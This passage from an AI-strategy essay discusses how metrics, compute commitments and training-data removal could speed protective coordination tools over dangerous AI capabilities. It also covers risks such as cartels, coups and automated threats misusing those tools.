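Tests for coordination could also speed up AI in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that training for one metric can improve other skills, and recommend metrics with less of this spillover. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes automated negotiation as fairly safe in this respect because it is peripheral to AI progress. Automated negotiation could increase excitement about AI and attract investment, or it could slow progress slightly by drawing talent away from other work. Tools that automate research are riskier. If a better test of research judgement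 brought safety tools forward by six months and all of AI forward by two, safety research would gain four months relative to the rest of AI, but hospitals would have two months less to update their software.

Market forces could also make the effort redundant, either because companies would have built the same test anyway or because cheaper AI makes the work trivial to repeat later. Forethought therefore suggests choosing neglected skills and work that is hard to automate, such as collecting people's judgements. It also prefers datasets to tools tailored to one model, because the next model may make such tools obsolete.

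### Directing computing power

Once AI does much of AI research, the people who allocate computing power will have more say over which skills improve. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore want company leaders and governments to commit some computing power to protective applications in advance. Such a commitment could matter a great deal, because changing research priorities would then require little more than reassigning machines.

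Computing power can't replace a training signal. It would help most with compliance monitoring and simulated negotiation, where programs can score millions of attempts. For strategic advice, the same computing power would mostly over-train the model against expert ratings.

Extra computing while a model works on a problem may be more useful. Coordination tools could use it to explore many possible agreements and estimate how different coalitions would view each one. A treaty with ten open issues and three options for each allows 59,049 packages, far more than diplomats could discuss. A program could rank them all in seconds if it knew what each party wanted. The parties have reasons to hide that, so the ranking would still depend on enough trust for them to share it.

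Companies also have little commercial reason to make such commitments. A company that diverted computing from its coding products would bear the cost itself, while its competitors would share the benefit of a safer world. Public money could change this, but only if governments already see the danger, and seeing it requires some of the foresight that the tools are supposed to supply.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

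The remaining option is for developers to slow the dangerous skills by removing material about cyberattacks or weapons before training. This had a limited effect on hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept most of its new ability after Moonshot removed the attack material. Removal should work better for biology, because knowledge of how to handle a particular virus comes largely from specialised texts and a model can't easily rediscover it through ordinary practice. But the same texts help people who develop vaccines or track outbreaks.

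Anyone who downloads a model can train the removed material back in. Every leading developer also has to take part. If five companies each had an independent 80% chance of removing the material, all five would do so only about a third of the time.

Forethought recommends concentrating on speeding up protective tools, partly because one group can build a good forecasting system without anyone's permission, whereas a delay fails as soon as one developer goes ahead. Slowing others down also makes enemies, while most people will support a useful tool. The argument is persuasive for a small organisation deciding where to spend its effort. It is less persuasive for governments, which can impose rules on every developer in their territory, and Forethought itself thinks slowing risky developments should be part of the strategy.

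### Coordination tools in the wrong hands

The case for all of these levers assumes that coordinating skills are good to have. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some coordination tools could help a small group gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* also lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots as possible uses, especially for tools that keep their users' communications confidential. It still says that speeding up some versions would probably be beneficial on balance.

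Tools that make commitments credible can be especially dangerous because they also make threats credible. Imagine a government that threatens its neighbour with a cyberattack that would cost the neighbour $50 million. If the neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance of the attack, it is worth paying at most about $5 million to avoid it. A system that launched the attack automatically unless the neighbour paid would raise that to nearly $50 million. If several governments had such systems, they might race to make their threats first. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also worry that commitment tools could lock in choices before people are wise enough to make them well.

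Armed groups would benefit from finding partners as well. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that they now struggle to cooperate because they risk exposure, can't verify one another and have trouble finding compatible allies. AI could reduce all three problems. According to the paper, this would probably lead to more attempted attacks, and more severe ones are a realistic possibility if groups combine their abilities. The paper rates a higher success rate as unlikely, because cooperation depends on lasting relationships that AI can't yet replace.

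Coordinating skills can also be used for harm, which makes the comparison with dangerous skills less clear. Negotiation has the second-best practice signal of the coordinating skills, and a model trained to find profitable deals will also find them for a cartel. Changing how deals are scored would partly address this. If two companies each gain $10 million by fixing prices and their customers lose $30 million, a reward based only on the companies' gains scores the deal at +20, while one that includes the customers' losses scores it at −10. A developer can easily include outsiders' losses in a simulation, but in a real negotiation somebody has to identify the outsiders and estimate what they would lose.
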